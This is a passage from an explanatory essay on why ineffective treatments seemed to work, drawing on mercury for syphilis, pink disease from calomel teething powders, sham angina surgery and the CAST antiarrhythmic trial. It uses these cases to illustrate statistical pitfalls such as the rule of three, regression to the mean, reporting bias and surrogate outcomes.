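The surgeons did not assign the men to treatment at random, and Ware does not describe how they chose whom to treat with mercury. Neither a preference for severe cases nor one for mild cases would explain both results by itself. If the surgeons kept mercury for the worst sores, that would explain the slower healing, but those men should also have had more secondary symptoms, and they had fewer. If the surgeons gave it to the milder cases, that would explain the low rate of secondary symptoms but not the slow healing.

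Other differences could still have affected the counts. Surgeons who left out mercury usually kept the patient in bed on a mostly liquid diet, and they had a reason to watch him closely. Rose, the surgeon to a battalion in London, found secondary symptoms in about a third of the men he treated without mercury, often so slight that he would have missed them if he hadn't looked. Two colleagues, Thomson and Guthrie, counted only symptoms of some importance and found them in about one in ten. The army's rate was one in twenty. Since the count depends so much on how closely the surgeon looks, closer watching could explain part of the gap between 4.9% and 1.8%.

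Ware saw a more basic problem in the diagnosis. Most genital sores were not syphilis, but the army averaged the healing times of all of them together. Another army surgeon, Hennen, had identified 20 of his 105 cases as true chancres. If the army had a similar share, four-fifths of the sores in its average were not syphilis. True chancres might have healed more slowly without mercury, and the average could have hidden the difference. Guthrie reported that true chancres took six to twenty-six weeks to heal without mercury, and he thought a moderate course would have healed the slow cases in a half or a third of the time. Surgeons gave mercury after all to 65 of the 1,940 men, mostly because the sore was slow to heal or something else had gone wrong, and Ware suspected that these were the true chancres.

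The inquiry refuted the belief that syphilis always progresses without mercury. The several thousand sores must have included hundreds of chancres, yet every man treated without mercury was fit for duty when he left the hospital. The inquiry also gave some evidence that mercury prevents secondary symptoms. Ware noted that all the surgeons' figures supported this, although their rates differed widely.

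### A diagnosis that protected the remedy

Surgeons had long seen patients with every sign of syphilis recover without mercury. They decided that these patients had had a different disease, pseudo-syphilis, rather than concluding that syphilis sometimes heals by itself. The term appears in the title of an 1821 review, *Syphilis, Pseudo-Syphilis, Mercury*.

Richard Carmichael, who worked at a large hospital for venereal disease, developed this idea furthest. He divided such diseases into four classes and held that only the fourth, true syphilis, needed mercury. He thought it unnecessary and sometimes very harmful in the other three. Among what must have been many hundreds of patients, he found only three clear cases of true chancre. At the rate Hennen found, about 19 in every hundred would have had it. Ware explained that Carmichael found so few because he had always assumed that chancre could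 not heal without mercury, and so considered "recovery without it a proof that there was no syphilis".

Surgeons also often treated the healing of a doubtful sore under mercury as conclusive evidence of syphilis, though Ware pointed out that mercury seemed to benefit patients with quite different complaints too. Together, the two rules meant that no recovery could count against mercury. Surgeons credited it with curing syphilis when a patient took it and recovered, and they concluded that a patient who recovered without it had never had the disease. If a patient took mercury and relapsed, they could cite Judd's warning about small doses. A surgeon could apply these rules honestly for a lifetime and always see mercury succeed.

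Fergusson defended the belief differently. He accepted that the Portuguese had syphilis, but supposed that it had grown milder in Portugal over generations because nobody had treated it with powerful remedies. Alison later explained in much the same way why pneumonia patients no longer needed bleeding.

Doctors could avoid this problem by making the diagnosis without looking at the result of treatment. Hennen did this when he classed 20 sores as true chancres by their features and then healed all of them without mercury. The army instead counted every sore, whatever the surgeon called it, which avoided the problem but mixed syphilis with other complaints. Carmichael himself eventually accepted, in an appendix to his last book, that even a true chancre can heal without mercury, though he still thought mercury made it heal faster.

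### The patients whom Boeck left untreated

Half a century after the army inquiry, doctors were still arguing about how to give mercury and knew little about what happened to patients who took none. An 1868 article, *The Course and Effects of Syphilis When Untreated by Any Remedies*, complained that the rival advocates of mercury had nearly lost sight of how the disease develops when left untreated.

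The evidence came from Caesar Boeck, a professor in Oslo. Between 1890 and 1910 he kept about 2,000 patients with primary or secondary syphilis in hospital until their symptoms had gone, and gave them no mercury. He did this because of what he believed treatment did to the disease, not as an experiment, so he had no treated group for comparison. But later doctors used his records to find out what had become of the patients. *The Oslo Study of Untreated Syphilis* (Gjestland, 1955) found only one other group of patients whom doctors had deliberately denied treatment: men in Alabama whom US government doctors left untreated in order to compare their health with that of uninfected men.

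Bruusgaard, an earlier investigator, had information on 473 of Boeck's patients, mostly from ten to forty years after infection. By then 164 had died, 49 of them (about one in ten of the whole group) from syphilis. Thirteen (2.8%) had developed general paresis, a form of dementia, and six (1.3%) had tabes dorsalis, a disease of the spinal cord.

These figures probably make untreated syphilis look worse than it was. Bruusgaard had information on fewer than a quarter of the patients, and a hospital is more likely to learn what happened to those who fall ill or die. Ordinary death rates would have predicted only 88 deaths among these patients, so the group may have included too many people who were sick for any reason.

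Gjestland therefore went through the records again, but only for the 1,404 patients who had lived in Oslo. An *Editorial* on the restudy reports that he obtained usable information on about 80% of them. He estimated that 60 to 70% had gone through life with little trouble from the disease. An American pathologist, Rosahn, got a similar figure from 198 autopsies of people with untreated syphilis. He found no damage from the disease in 61% of them, and it was the main cause of death in 23%.

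Nearly every chancre would therefore have healed after a useless treatment for early syphilis, and about two patients in three would have lived mostly undisturbed by the disease. A doctor with this record would have had good reason to feel confident, even though perhaps a third of the patients would still have come to serious harm.

### Whether mercury did any good

Mercury probably had some effect against syphilis. The best evidence is the army's lower rate of secondary symptoms, and the other surgeons' reports support it. Guthrie, for example, found secondary symptoms in about one in 75 men who took mercury and one in ten of those who did not.

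Later doctors offered weaker evidence. An 1878 article, *Mercurial Treatment of Syphilis*, describes how American physicians gave up mercury, found that their patients' cures were only temporary, and went back to it. But patients relapse under any treatment that leaves the natural course unchanged, and the article doesn't compare their relapses with those of patients who took mercury. The London surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson observed that some treated patients caught syphilis a second time, and took this as a sign that they had cleared the first infection. That is better evidence of a cure than a healed sore. Still, about a third of untreated patients also clear the infection, so Hutchinson would have had to show that reinfection was more common after mercury.

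Earlier surgeons had regarded salivation as essential to the cure, but Hutchinson told doctors to avoid it if possible. According to *Mercury in Syphilis*, a summary of his conclusions from 1874, he considered mercury a true antidote and wanted patients to take it for a very long time, and salivation forced doctors to stop treatment too early. If he was right that mercury worked, the earlier surgeons had used a drug with some value in a way that did a great deal of unnecessary harm.

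No one knows whether mercury prevented late syphilis, the outcome that mattered most. To find out, doctors would have had to assign patients to mercury or no mercury and follow them for decades. By the time such trials became common, doctors had better drugs. Arsenic compounds came into use around 1910, followed by bismuth, and then penicillin in the 1940s. Tertiary syphilis became far rarer once doctors treated the early stages with penicillin, according to *Acquired syphilis*.

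### Calomel for teething babies

Mercury remained in use for babies after it had declined as a general remedy for fevers. Parents gave them calomel, a mercury-based laxative, in powders that were supposed to ease teething. An analysis in *Teething Syrups and Powders* (1870) found that one English brand was 42% calomel. Yandell, who had become cautious about giving calomel to older children, still called it "preeminently the medicine for infants".

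Doctors knew that large amounts of mercury could kill a child. *Death from Salivation in a Child* (1840) describes the death of a seven-year-old girl in Missouri who had dysentery and took small doses of calomel totalling about sixty grains (nearly four grams). The editors noted that her doctor had only done what others did, "generally, with impunity".

The powders also caused pink disease, or acrodynia, which nobody recognised as mercury poisoning for decades. It mostly affected children between six months and two years old. A memorandum in the *Interim Report on the Pink Disease Survey*, a study by British family doctors in the mid-1950s, describes the symptoms. The child becomes miserable, stops eating, sleeps badly, sweats heavily and hides from the light. The hands and feet turn pink and later peel, and the muscles go limp. Many of these children also salivated and had sore, swollen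 gums, which surgeons had once looked for in adults.

Swift, an Australian doctor, gave the first full description of pink disease in 1914. Magill recounts in *Mercury Poisoning in Children* that it took until 1948 for two teams, one in Cincinnati and one in Switzerland, to report raised mercury levels in patients' blood and urine. Some people who had pink disease as children are still alive. In *Mercury exposure, pink disease and Young's syndrome*, Brown, Hendley and Ahmad (2025) describe a man whose mother had put teething powder on his gums for twelve weeks, starting when he was six months old.

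### Why parents and doctors could not see it

Most babies who took the powders stayed well. eMedicine estimates that in the early twentieth century pink disease affected as many as 1 in 500 children exposed to mercury. At that risk, a mother who gave the powder to four children had a better than 99% chance that none would get the disease. A doctor who recommended it for a hundred babies had an 82% chance of seeing no cases.

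A simple formula gives the limit of what such experience can show. Suppose that n people have used a treatment and none of them has come to harm. If each runs the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small risks ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

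$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no cases appear among n people, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The doctor with a hundred healthy babies can rule out only a risk above about 3%, which is fifteen times the real risk. He would need about 1,500 babies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The same limit applies to testing AI systems for rare failures.

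The rule also applies to favorable results in small groups. Ware mentions a regiment in which none of 68 men, including 28 with chancres, had any return of the disease. For the men with chancres, that result is compatible with a risk of relapse of up to about 11%.

The real limit is higher than 3/n, because the formula assumes that the observer would notice a case and connect it with the treatment. Magill describes a toddler in Northern Ireland whose mother had bought a belt from a local healer to cure his eczema. The belt contained metallic mercury. The boy wore it for a month, and his symptoms began a week after he stopped wearing it. His doctors suspected mercury only because they recognised pink disease and questioned the family about possible sources.

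Most doctors saw too few cases to recognise a pattern. In the British survey, 930 doctors reported 189 cases over two years, or about one case per doctor every ten years.

### What the minister told Parliament

British officials moved slowly after 1948. In April 1952 an MP asked the Ministry of Health to investigate teething powders and publicise the results. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gives the reply that there was "not yet definite evidence to justify general publicity" (*teething powders*). The main manufacturer withdrew its calomel powder in December 1953, after two babies had died from heavy doses. The following month the Home Secretary said he had no power to ban calomel from such powders (Hansard, 1954). In March 1955 officials were still considering whether public child welfare clinics should stop supplying mercury preparations altogether (Hansard, 1955).

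A week later Iain Macleod, the Minister of Health, said in a written answer in Hansard (1955) that the degree of association between mercury and pink disease had not been clearly established. He added that many cases had no demonstrable connection with mercury, and that "the great majority of children" who had taken it showed no sign of the disease. In 1952 and 1953, doctors had certified 64 children under five as dying of pink disease and four as dying of mercury poisoning. Two certificates mentioned both.

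Macleod was right that most exposed children stayed well, but this was hardly evidence that mercury was safe. If mercury makes one child in 500 ill, the other 499 show no sign. He needed to compare the rate of pink disease among children who had taken mercury with the rate among those who had not, and his answer gave neither.

The cases with no known exposure to mercury were a better reason for doubt, because if many children got pink disease without it, something else must also have caused the disease. But parents often could not have known that they had given their children mercury. The MP who asked for the inquiry in 1952 had complained that the analysis printed on the packets omitted mercury, and children could also absorb it from ointments. The death certificates don't resolve this either, because a doctor who did not believe that mercury caused pink disease had no reason to record it.

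Macleod suggested that a few infants might be exceptionally sensitive to mercury. That is still the usual explanation, although nobody has established what makes them sensitive.

### The decline after withdrawal

The family doctors behind the survey used the withdrawal of the powders as a test. If mercury was a cause, pink disease should become rarer. Ninety-four doctors in the south-west of England agreed to report every new case from May 1955, along with every child who took mercury and stayed well. When the interim report appeared, they had reported no children of either kind. Earlier, 97 doctors in that region had reported 12 cases in two years. At that rate, the 94 doctors would have seen about six cases in a full year. Even if the report came out after only half a year, they would have expected about three, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in twenty.

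That was a small result from one region, but the decline lasted. Magill, writing about twenty years later, calls the decline dramatic and says doctors had published very few cases since.

This is only a before-and-after comparison, like most of the hospital figures on bloodletting, but here other findings support it. Patients had raised mercury levels, and the disease reappeared when children were exposed to mercury in other forms. Hansard (1966) mentions a case that doctors attributed to a mercury ointment. *Five Hundred Years of Mercury Exposure and Adaptation* describes an outbreak among babies in Argentina whose nappies had been treated with a mercury fungicide, though it adds that the mass poisonings in Japan did not produce the syndrome. The form of mercury or the sensitivity of the child may explain the difference. Few doctors now doubt that the powders were the main cause of pink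 disease in Britain.

Doctors who treated pink disease had to allow for its natural course too, since most children recovered over weeks or months. Some gave drugs that bind mercury, to help the body excrete it. But in a controlled trial in Australia in 1960, one of these drugs brought no significant improvement and did not even increase the amount of mercury the children excreted. The toddler with the belt gradually got better after taking a similar drug for a week, but Magill concluded that his recovery "was almost certainly unrelated to therapy".

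## Why useless treatments look successful and spread

Few doctors have been as careful as Magill, who did not credit the drug when the toddler with the mercury belt got better. Several things can make a useless treatment look successful, and a doctor who guards against one may still be misled by another.

### Patients who would have recovered anyway

The simplest reason is natural recovery. Most pneumonia patients survived whatever their doctors did, and the first sore of syphilis heals by itself, so treatments for either disease usually seemed to work.

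Counting how many of his own patients recover doesn't help a doctor much in judging a treatment. Suppose he treats fifty pneumonia patients, of whom 80% would recover without him. He should expect about 40 recoveries if the treatment is useless, 42 or 43 if it prevents a quarter of the deaths, and 37 or 38 if it increases deaths by a quarter. But luck alone typically moves the count by about three in either direction, so he can't reliably tell the three treatments apart from his own record, even if he knows the 80% figure.

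The problem disappears when patients hardly ever recover by themselves and the treatment works at once. Wartolowska, Beard and Carr (2017), in *The use of placebos in controlled trials of surgical interventions*, give the example of puncturing the eardrum to treat some kinds of long-standing deafness, which can restore hearing so dramatically that no comparison group is needed. They contrast this with Menière's disease, an inner-ear illness whose symptoms fluctuate and sometimes vanish. Thomsen, a surgeon who tested an operation for it in 1981, wrote that uncontrolled studies of such a disease are "without any value".

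### Coming for help at the worst moment

Regression to the mean can make a treatment look good even if nobody ever recovers. Whenever people single out an unusually bad value of something that varies, the next value tends to be closer to the average. This made mercury look better than it was, because patients came for treatment when their symptoms were at their worst.

Suppose, for example, that people catch two colds a year on average and that everyone runs the same risk, so that only luck makes one year worse than another. About one person in seven will have four or more colds in a given year, and this group will average 4.5. If they all volunteer for a cold vaccine that does nothing, they will average two colds the following year, and the vaccine will seem to have prevented more than half of their colds.

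In reality some people do catch more colds than others every year, so the drop is smaller. A simple formula, which holds at least approximately in many such cases, gives its size:

$$\text{expected value next year} = m + r\,(x - m)$$

Here m is the average for everybody, x is the person's number this year, and r is the correlation between one year and the next. If only luck matters, r is 0 and people return to the average. If differences between people last perfectly, r is 1 and nobody changes. With an average of two colds a year and r at 0.5, somebody who had five colds this year should expect 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 next year, a drop of 30% without any treatment. The same formula applies when a researcher picks the best of many training runs and repeats it with a new seed.

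For this reason, according to *James Angus Doull and the well controlled common cold*, researchers who studied colds in the early twentieth century commonly asked whether people volunteered because they had a lot of colds and "hope to receive benefit". A control group drawn from the same volunteers solves the problem, because its members regress by the same amount. In *Cold vaccines*, Diehl, Baker and Cowan (1938) gave their control group lactose capsules and found that an oral vaccine had no effect, although earlier trials had reported one. In response to people who swore that they caught fewer colds when they took vitamin C, Diehl (1971) noted that many others could report years without a cold while not taking the tablets.

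### Operations in which the surgeon tied nothing

A treatment can also relieve patients because they believe in it. Doctors call this a placebo response. A placebo is a sham treatment that looks like the real one. The best-known early evidence from surgery concerns angina, chest pain that occurs when the heart gets too little blood.

The internal mammary arteries run down the inside of the chest wall, and small vessels connect them to the arteries of the heart. Surgeons reasoned that if they tied the mammary arteries shut, more blood would reach the heart. The operation needed only a local anaesthetic and a small cut between the ribs, and an Italian surgeon, Fieschi, first performed it in 1939, according to *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion*. It became popular in the 1950s. *Sham Surgery's Role in the Controversy Over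 Coronary Stenting* (Dinerstein, 2017) describes 304 patients who all had the operation. Within a month, 57% reported good or excellent improvement, which in most cases lasted for months or years. *Reader's Digest* ran an enthusiastic article about the operation.

Two small trials then compared the operation with a sham, in which patients got only the skin incisions. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed them knew who had received the sham. Cobb and his colleagues published the first trial in 1959, and *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016) reports its results. Dimond, Kittle and Crockett published the second, from Kansas City, in 1960 as *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*.

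| Patients who reported lasting or significant improvement | Arteries tied | Sham operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb, 1959 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Dimond, 1960 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 5 |
| Both trials | 15 of 21 (71%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

In the Kansas City records, some patients were convinced that the sham operation had helped them. One man had needed fifteen nitroglycerin tablets a day for his pain. Afterward he took perhaps one a week, ran his farm machinery and wrote, "Believe I'm cured." Another told his doctor he had felt the difference the moment the surgeon tied off his arteries, but the surgeon had not tied them. According to the medical website EMCrit, a patient in Cobb's trial with particularly severe symptoms reported complete relief six months after the sham.

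Exercise tests did not support the patients' reports. Thirteen of the fifteen Kansas City patients with lasting relief still had an abnormal electrocardiogram when they exerted themselves about as much as before. In Cobb's trial, only two patients did better on the exercise tests afterwards, and neither had had the arteries tied.

These trials were tiny, and Dinerstein points out that all five women in Cobb's trial were in the group that had the real operation. Even with both trials pooled, the margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points either way, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. But they did refute the surgeons' argument that the operation must work because patients felt better. Surgeons gave it up, according to *Quality of Life Assessment in Trials of Revascularization for Chronic Stable Angina*. Doctors later gave up a laser treatment for angina, which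 many had thought effective in the 1990s, after a placebo-controlled trial showed no effect.

Bigler, Kieninger-Gräfitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Efficacy of Permanent Internal Mammary Artery Occlusion in Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, retested the old idea in a larger trial in Bern. They assigned 50 patients to have one mammary artery closed with a small plug and 51 to a sham procedure. Six weeks later, the treated group lasted 23 seconds longer on a treadmill than before and the sham group 4 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team had planned to enroll 246 patients but recruited too slowly.

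Other measurements favoured the plug. The team briefly blocked a heart artery with a balloon and measured how much blood still got through by other routes. This supply rose after the plug and fell after the sham, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. But regression to the mean may explain a good part of it, because the plug group happened to start lower, at 0.120 on the index against 0.168, and the two groups finished close together, at 0.142 and 0.126. The effect on chest pain during the blockage is harder to explain away. The pain eased or disappeared in 20 of 48 patients with the plug and 9 of 47 without. The operation may therefore have some effect, though far less than the patients of the 1950s believed.

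Some of the relief after a sham operation has causes other than the placebo response. *The sham effect of invasive interventions in chronic coronary syndromes* pools the sham groups of 16 heart trials, with 546 patients, and finds that angina attacks fell by 53%. But this figure compares the same patients before and after the sham. Many of them probably entered the trials during a bad spell, so some of the improvement is regression to the mean. Better care during the trial may also have contributed. To isolate the placebo response, researchers need a third group that gets neither the real procedure nor the sham.

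Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche reviewed trials that compared a placebo with no treatment. According to Hostiuc and colleagues' summary of the review, placebos had a significant effect on outcomes that patients report themselves, such as pain, but not on objective ones, such as blood pressure. If that is right, a placebo response can explain why bled patients felt calmer, but it probably doesn't explain why most of them survived.

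### Who is left to report

One of the five Kansas City patients who had the sham operation felt well two and four weeks later. At six weeks he was optimistic and told his doctor he felt much better, but he died the next day after moderate exertion. Dimond and colleagues recorded his death because they were following a fixed list of patients. If they had instead sent a questionnaire to former patients a few months later, he could not have answered, and all four replies from the sham group would have been favourable.

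Failures also go unreported when the patients survive. People like to recommend a remedy that seemed to cure them and have less reason to talk about one that did nothing. Suppose that 70% of patients improve whatever they take, and that one in five of those who improve tells others about the remedy, but only one in twenty of the rest does. Out of a thousand patients, 140 will praise the remedy and 15 will complain, so 90% of the reports will be favourable even though the remedy is useless. The ratio of good to bad reports is the ratio of patients who improved to those who didn't, multiplied by how much more likely the first group is to speak up.

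*The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies* (Hong, 2023) cites Mícheál de Barra's comparison of online product reviews with clinical trials, which found that this kind of reporting bias inflates the reputation of treatments. Collecting more reviews does not correct the bias, because the patients who don't write reviews are still left out.

### Credit for the last thing tried

Hong studies how people who try one treatment after another can mistakenly credit the last one for their recovery. He did fieldwork among the Nuosu in southwest China, where many people turned to traditional healing after hospital treatment brought no visible improvement. When they then got better, they credited the healer, and they often mentioned the hospital only when Hong asked.

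His model has two treatments, one faster than the other. People try one first, and if they have not recovered by the time their patience runs out, they switch to the other and give it the credit for their recovery. Let p be the share of people who try the faster treatment first. Let φ₁ be the share of its users who recover before losing patience, and φ₂ the same share for the slower one. Two groups end up crediting the faster treatment: those who took it first and recovered in time, and those who took the slower one first and then switched. Their combined share is

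$$p\,\phi_1 + (1-p)(1-\phi_2)$$

In the simplest version, each new generation tries first whatever the previous one credited. The shares stop changing when this expression equals p, which happens at

$$p^* = \frac{1-\phi_2}{2-\phi_1-\phi_2}$$

Suppose people recover in five days on average with the faster treatment and ten with the slower one, each with a standard deviation of two days. If they wait eight days before switching treatments, 7% credit the slower one. If they wait five days, 33% do, and if they wait two days, 48% do. The slower treatment could be useless, with ten days being how long the illness lasts untreated, and nearly half of the people who switch after two days would still credit it.

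Because the better treatment has a good reputation, more people try it first, and so more people also give up on it just before it would have worked. A treatment that works almost immediately avoids this error. Hong mentions Western eye surgery in southern China in the late nineteenth century, which quickly displaced the local alternatives because patients could see the result at once.

The model depends on the strong assumption that people always credit their most recent treatment, however briefly they have taken it. Some would surely suspect that an earlier treatment had just needed more time. In Hong's simulations, the useless treatment can also die out, mainly when people are patient and learn from only a few others, so some never hear of it.

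### How a useless remedy can spread faster than a good one

These errors explain why people keep a useless remedy. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, asked how such a remedy spreads in the first place, and found that being useless can help it. In their model a sick person uses a remedy where others can see it, and other sick people copy it without judging whether it works. For an illness that people have once, and a remedy they use only while ill, the average number of converts per user is

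$$w = \frac{a_1}{\mu + \nu + \eta + \tau + \sigma}$$

All the quantities on the right are rates per year. A sick user converts others to the remedy at rate a₁. He stops converting people when he dies of something else (μ) or of the disease (ν), gives up the remedy (η), or recovers, and the denominator adds the rates of these events. Recovery has a natural rate σ and an extra rate τ due to the remedy, so τ is zero for a useless remedy and negative for a harmful one. Dividing 1 by the denominator gives the average time he spends ill and using the remedy, and multiplying that time by a₁ gives the average number of people he converts.

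People give up a remedy sooner if they recover slowly on it:

$$\eta = \rho\, e^{-\alpha(\sigma+\tau)}$$

ρ is the rate at which they would give up the treatment if they were not recovering at all, and α sets how strongly faster recovery lowers the rate at which they give up.

The default values are a₁ = 12, μ = 0.016, ν = 0.008, σ = 6, ρ = 40.1711 and α = 0.5. With these values, the illness lasts two months on average if nothing interferes, and a sick user converts one person a month. For a useless remedy, η is 2.0, the rates add up to 8.02, and w is about 1.50. For a remedy that doubles the recovery rate (τ = 6), η falls to 0.1, but the rates add up to 12.12, so w is only about 0.99.

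The useless remedy gains more converts because its users stay ill for longer. A quarter of them give it up dissatisfied, compared with fewer than 1% of those who use the good remedy, but the average user still spends about six and a half weeks ill and visibly taking it, against just over four weeks for the good one. This difference can determine whether a remedy survives, because a practice whose users win fewer than one convert each must eventually die out. A harmful remedy that halves the recovery rate wins 1.00 converts per user, slightly more than the one that doubles it.

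But the exact result depends on the numbers the team chose. A slightly better remedy raises the recovery rate and lowers the rate of giving up, and the two effects cancel when αη = 1. Tanaka and colleagues picked the odd-looking value of ρ so that this happens exactly at τ = 0, which makes a useless remedy spread best. With their ρ and α, the remedy that spreads best is the one that makes the illness last two months. If the illness naturally lasts four months, that remedy doubles the recovery rate.

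Other changes reverse the result more strongly. The table shows the converts per user, calculated from the paper's formulas with all other values at their defaults.

| Assumption | Useless remedy | Remedy that doubles the recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| One illness of two months, only sick users win converts | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| One illness of four months, only sick users win converts | 1.00 | 1.50 |
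| One illness of two months, healthy users also win converts, at a tenth of the rate | 1.94 | 11.27 |
| Illness returns after six healthy months on average, only sick users win converts | 2.38 | 15.40 |

In the last two cases, users of the good remedy keep favoring it for years after they recover, and others keep adopting it from them, either while they are healthy or when they fall ill again. Good remedies also do better if people give up bad ones more readily, or if observers can tell which remedy works. The team assumes observers can't tell, because they would need to know whether the user had the same illness and would have recovered anyway. That assumption is plausible for medicine but much less so for tools or food, where people can see the results.

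So the model proves only that a useless remedy can spread more than a good one. This is most likely with remedies for a single illness that people stop using once they are well. The model also describes patients who copy other patients, so it does not fit Rush or Broussais, who treated hundreds of people and taught students. Tanaka and colleagues exclude veterinarians for what seems to be a similar reason, but they do apply the model to horse owners, who for millennia have burned the legs of lame horses with hot irons. Many still did so in 2009, although trials had found the practice ineffective.

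### Bloodletting in unrelated cultures

Someone might still defend bloodletting because many peoples practised it. If cultures arrived at it independently, perhaps they had all noticed that it worked.

Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, searched a large database of anthropological reports and found bloodletting in many unrelated cultures around the world, so the prestige of European physicians can't fully explain its popularity. These cultures also bled patients for different complaints and in different ways. If they had all discovered a real effect, they would tend to agree on which illness it cured.

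The three researchers think that bloodletting appeals to the human mind. They tested this in the United States with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it to the next. Stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common therapies. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about bloodletting as people retold it.

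The experiments offer modest support for the theory, because remembering a story is very different from agreeing to be bled, and Americans may have heard of bloodletting even if they don't practise it. The survey of cultures still shows that a practice can appear all over the world without having worked anywhere, if people everywhere find it appealing for the same reason.

### Why centuries of use add so little evidence

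How much should a long record of success raise anybody's confidence? Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a treatment works, and then hears that a colleague has used it with success. If the treatment works, the colleague would report success 90% of the time. If it doesn't, he would still do so 80% of the time, for all the reasons above. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

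$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.43$$

The doctor's confidence should rise from 40% to 43%. The report is weak evidence because he would probably have heard the same thing about a useless treatment. A report of failure would be stronger evidence and would lower his confidence to 25%.

If each doctor's errors were independent of the others', ten reports of success would raise the probability to 68%, and fifty to more than 99%. But doctors who treat the same disease see the same natural recoveries, and their patients all come when their symptoms are worst. If this misled the first doctor, it will mislead the other forty-nine too. The support for bloodletting over two thousand years was mostly repetition of this kind. In the extreme case, where all the doctors share exactly the same bias, fifty reports are no better evidence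 than one, and the probability stays at 43%.

If the first row of the table above described the real world, a remedy that had spread widely would be more likely to be useless than one that had not.

A controlled comparison is worth far more because a useless treatment seldom passes it. Take a trial with 80% power, meaning that it detects a treatment that works 80% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the trial finds a benefit, the probability rises from 40% to

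$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.05} \approx 0.91$$

If it finds none, the probability falls to about 12%. A second success, in an independent trial of the same quality, would raise the 91% to over 99%.

The 5% covers only mistakes due to chance, but a trial can also be biased. If surgeons had compared tying the mammary arteries with no operation, the relief that patients got from a skin incision alone would have counted in favour of tying them. If that bias raised the false-positive rate to 50%, a successful trial would have increased the probability only to 52%, and a second trial with the same design would have had the same bias.

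## When the measured result improves and the real outcome does not

Even a large and careful controlled comparison can only show whether a practice changes what the researchers measured, which is often not what people care about. Heart patients want to live longer, but detecting a difference in deaths takes many patients and a long time. Researchers therefore often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. An easily measured result that stands in for the one people want is called a surrogate outcome.

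A surrogate can predict the real outcome well and still be useless for judging a treatment. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but nobody prevents cancer by washing off the stains. For a surrogate to be valid, the treatment must affect the real outcome only through the surrogate. If effects simply add up, this condition is easy to write down:

$$\text{total effect on the real outcome} = a\,b + c$$

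Here a is how much the treatment changes the surrogate, b is how much a change in the surrogate changes the real outcome, and c is the treatment's effect on the real outcome by other routes. A trial that measures only the surrogate estimates a. Anyone who infers a benefit from it assumes that b is substantial and that c is not harmful. For washing stained fingers, a is large but b is zero, and surgeons who made syphilis patients salivate had no better evidence about b. Measuring the surrogate more precisely improves only the estimate of a.

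### The drugs that stopped extra heartbeats

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* repeats the philosopher Howick's account that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they reduce the amount of blood the heart pumps and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills within minutes. Doctors also knew that survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die. It seemed to follow that a drug that stopped the beats would save lives.

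Flecainide and encainide did stop the irregular heartbeats. Flecainide came out of a search for a new anaesthetic, begun in 1966, and US regulators approved it in 1985 for a dangerous fast rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. By then, safety data had linked it to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with underlying heart disease.

After a pilot study with encouraging results, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a full trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, at 27 centres in June 1987. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They also needed at least six extra heartbeats an hour and a heart whose main chamber pumped out no more than 55% of its blood with each beat. The trial excluded people with long or very fast runs of abnormal beats,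 so most of its patients hardly noticed their extra beats.

Before randomization, every patient took a drug openly while doctors looked for one that worked. According to the trial's registry record, which Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reproduces, only patients who responded went on to the next stage. The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The drugs had therefore already succeeded, as judged by the surrogate, in every patient who entered the comparison.

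In April 1989 the safety monitoring board found 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo in the interim results, and the investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final report's totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Over ten months on average | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
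|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The death rate was 2.4 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from arrhythmia was 3.6 times as high, but the final counts give 2.6. The higher figure probably comes from the interim results. Trials that stop early because of a striking difference tend to exaggerate it somewhat, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference in deaths this large.

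### How a drug can work and still kill

Patients on the drugs had no more non-fatal heart attacks or non-fatal rhythm disturbances than patients on placebo, but they were more likely to die when they had a heart attack or rhythm disturbance.

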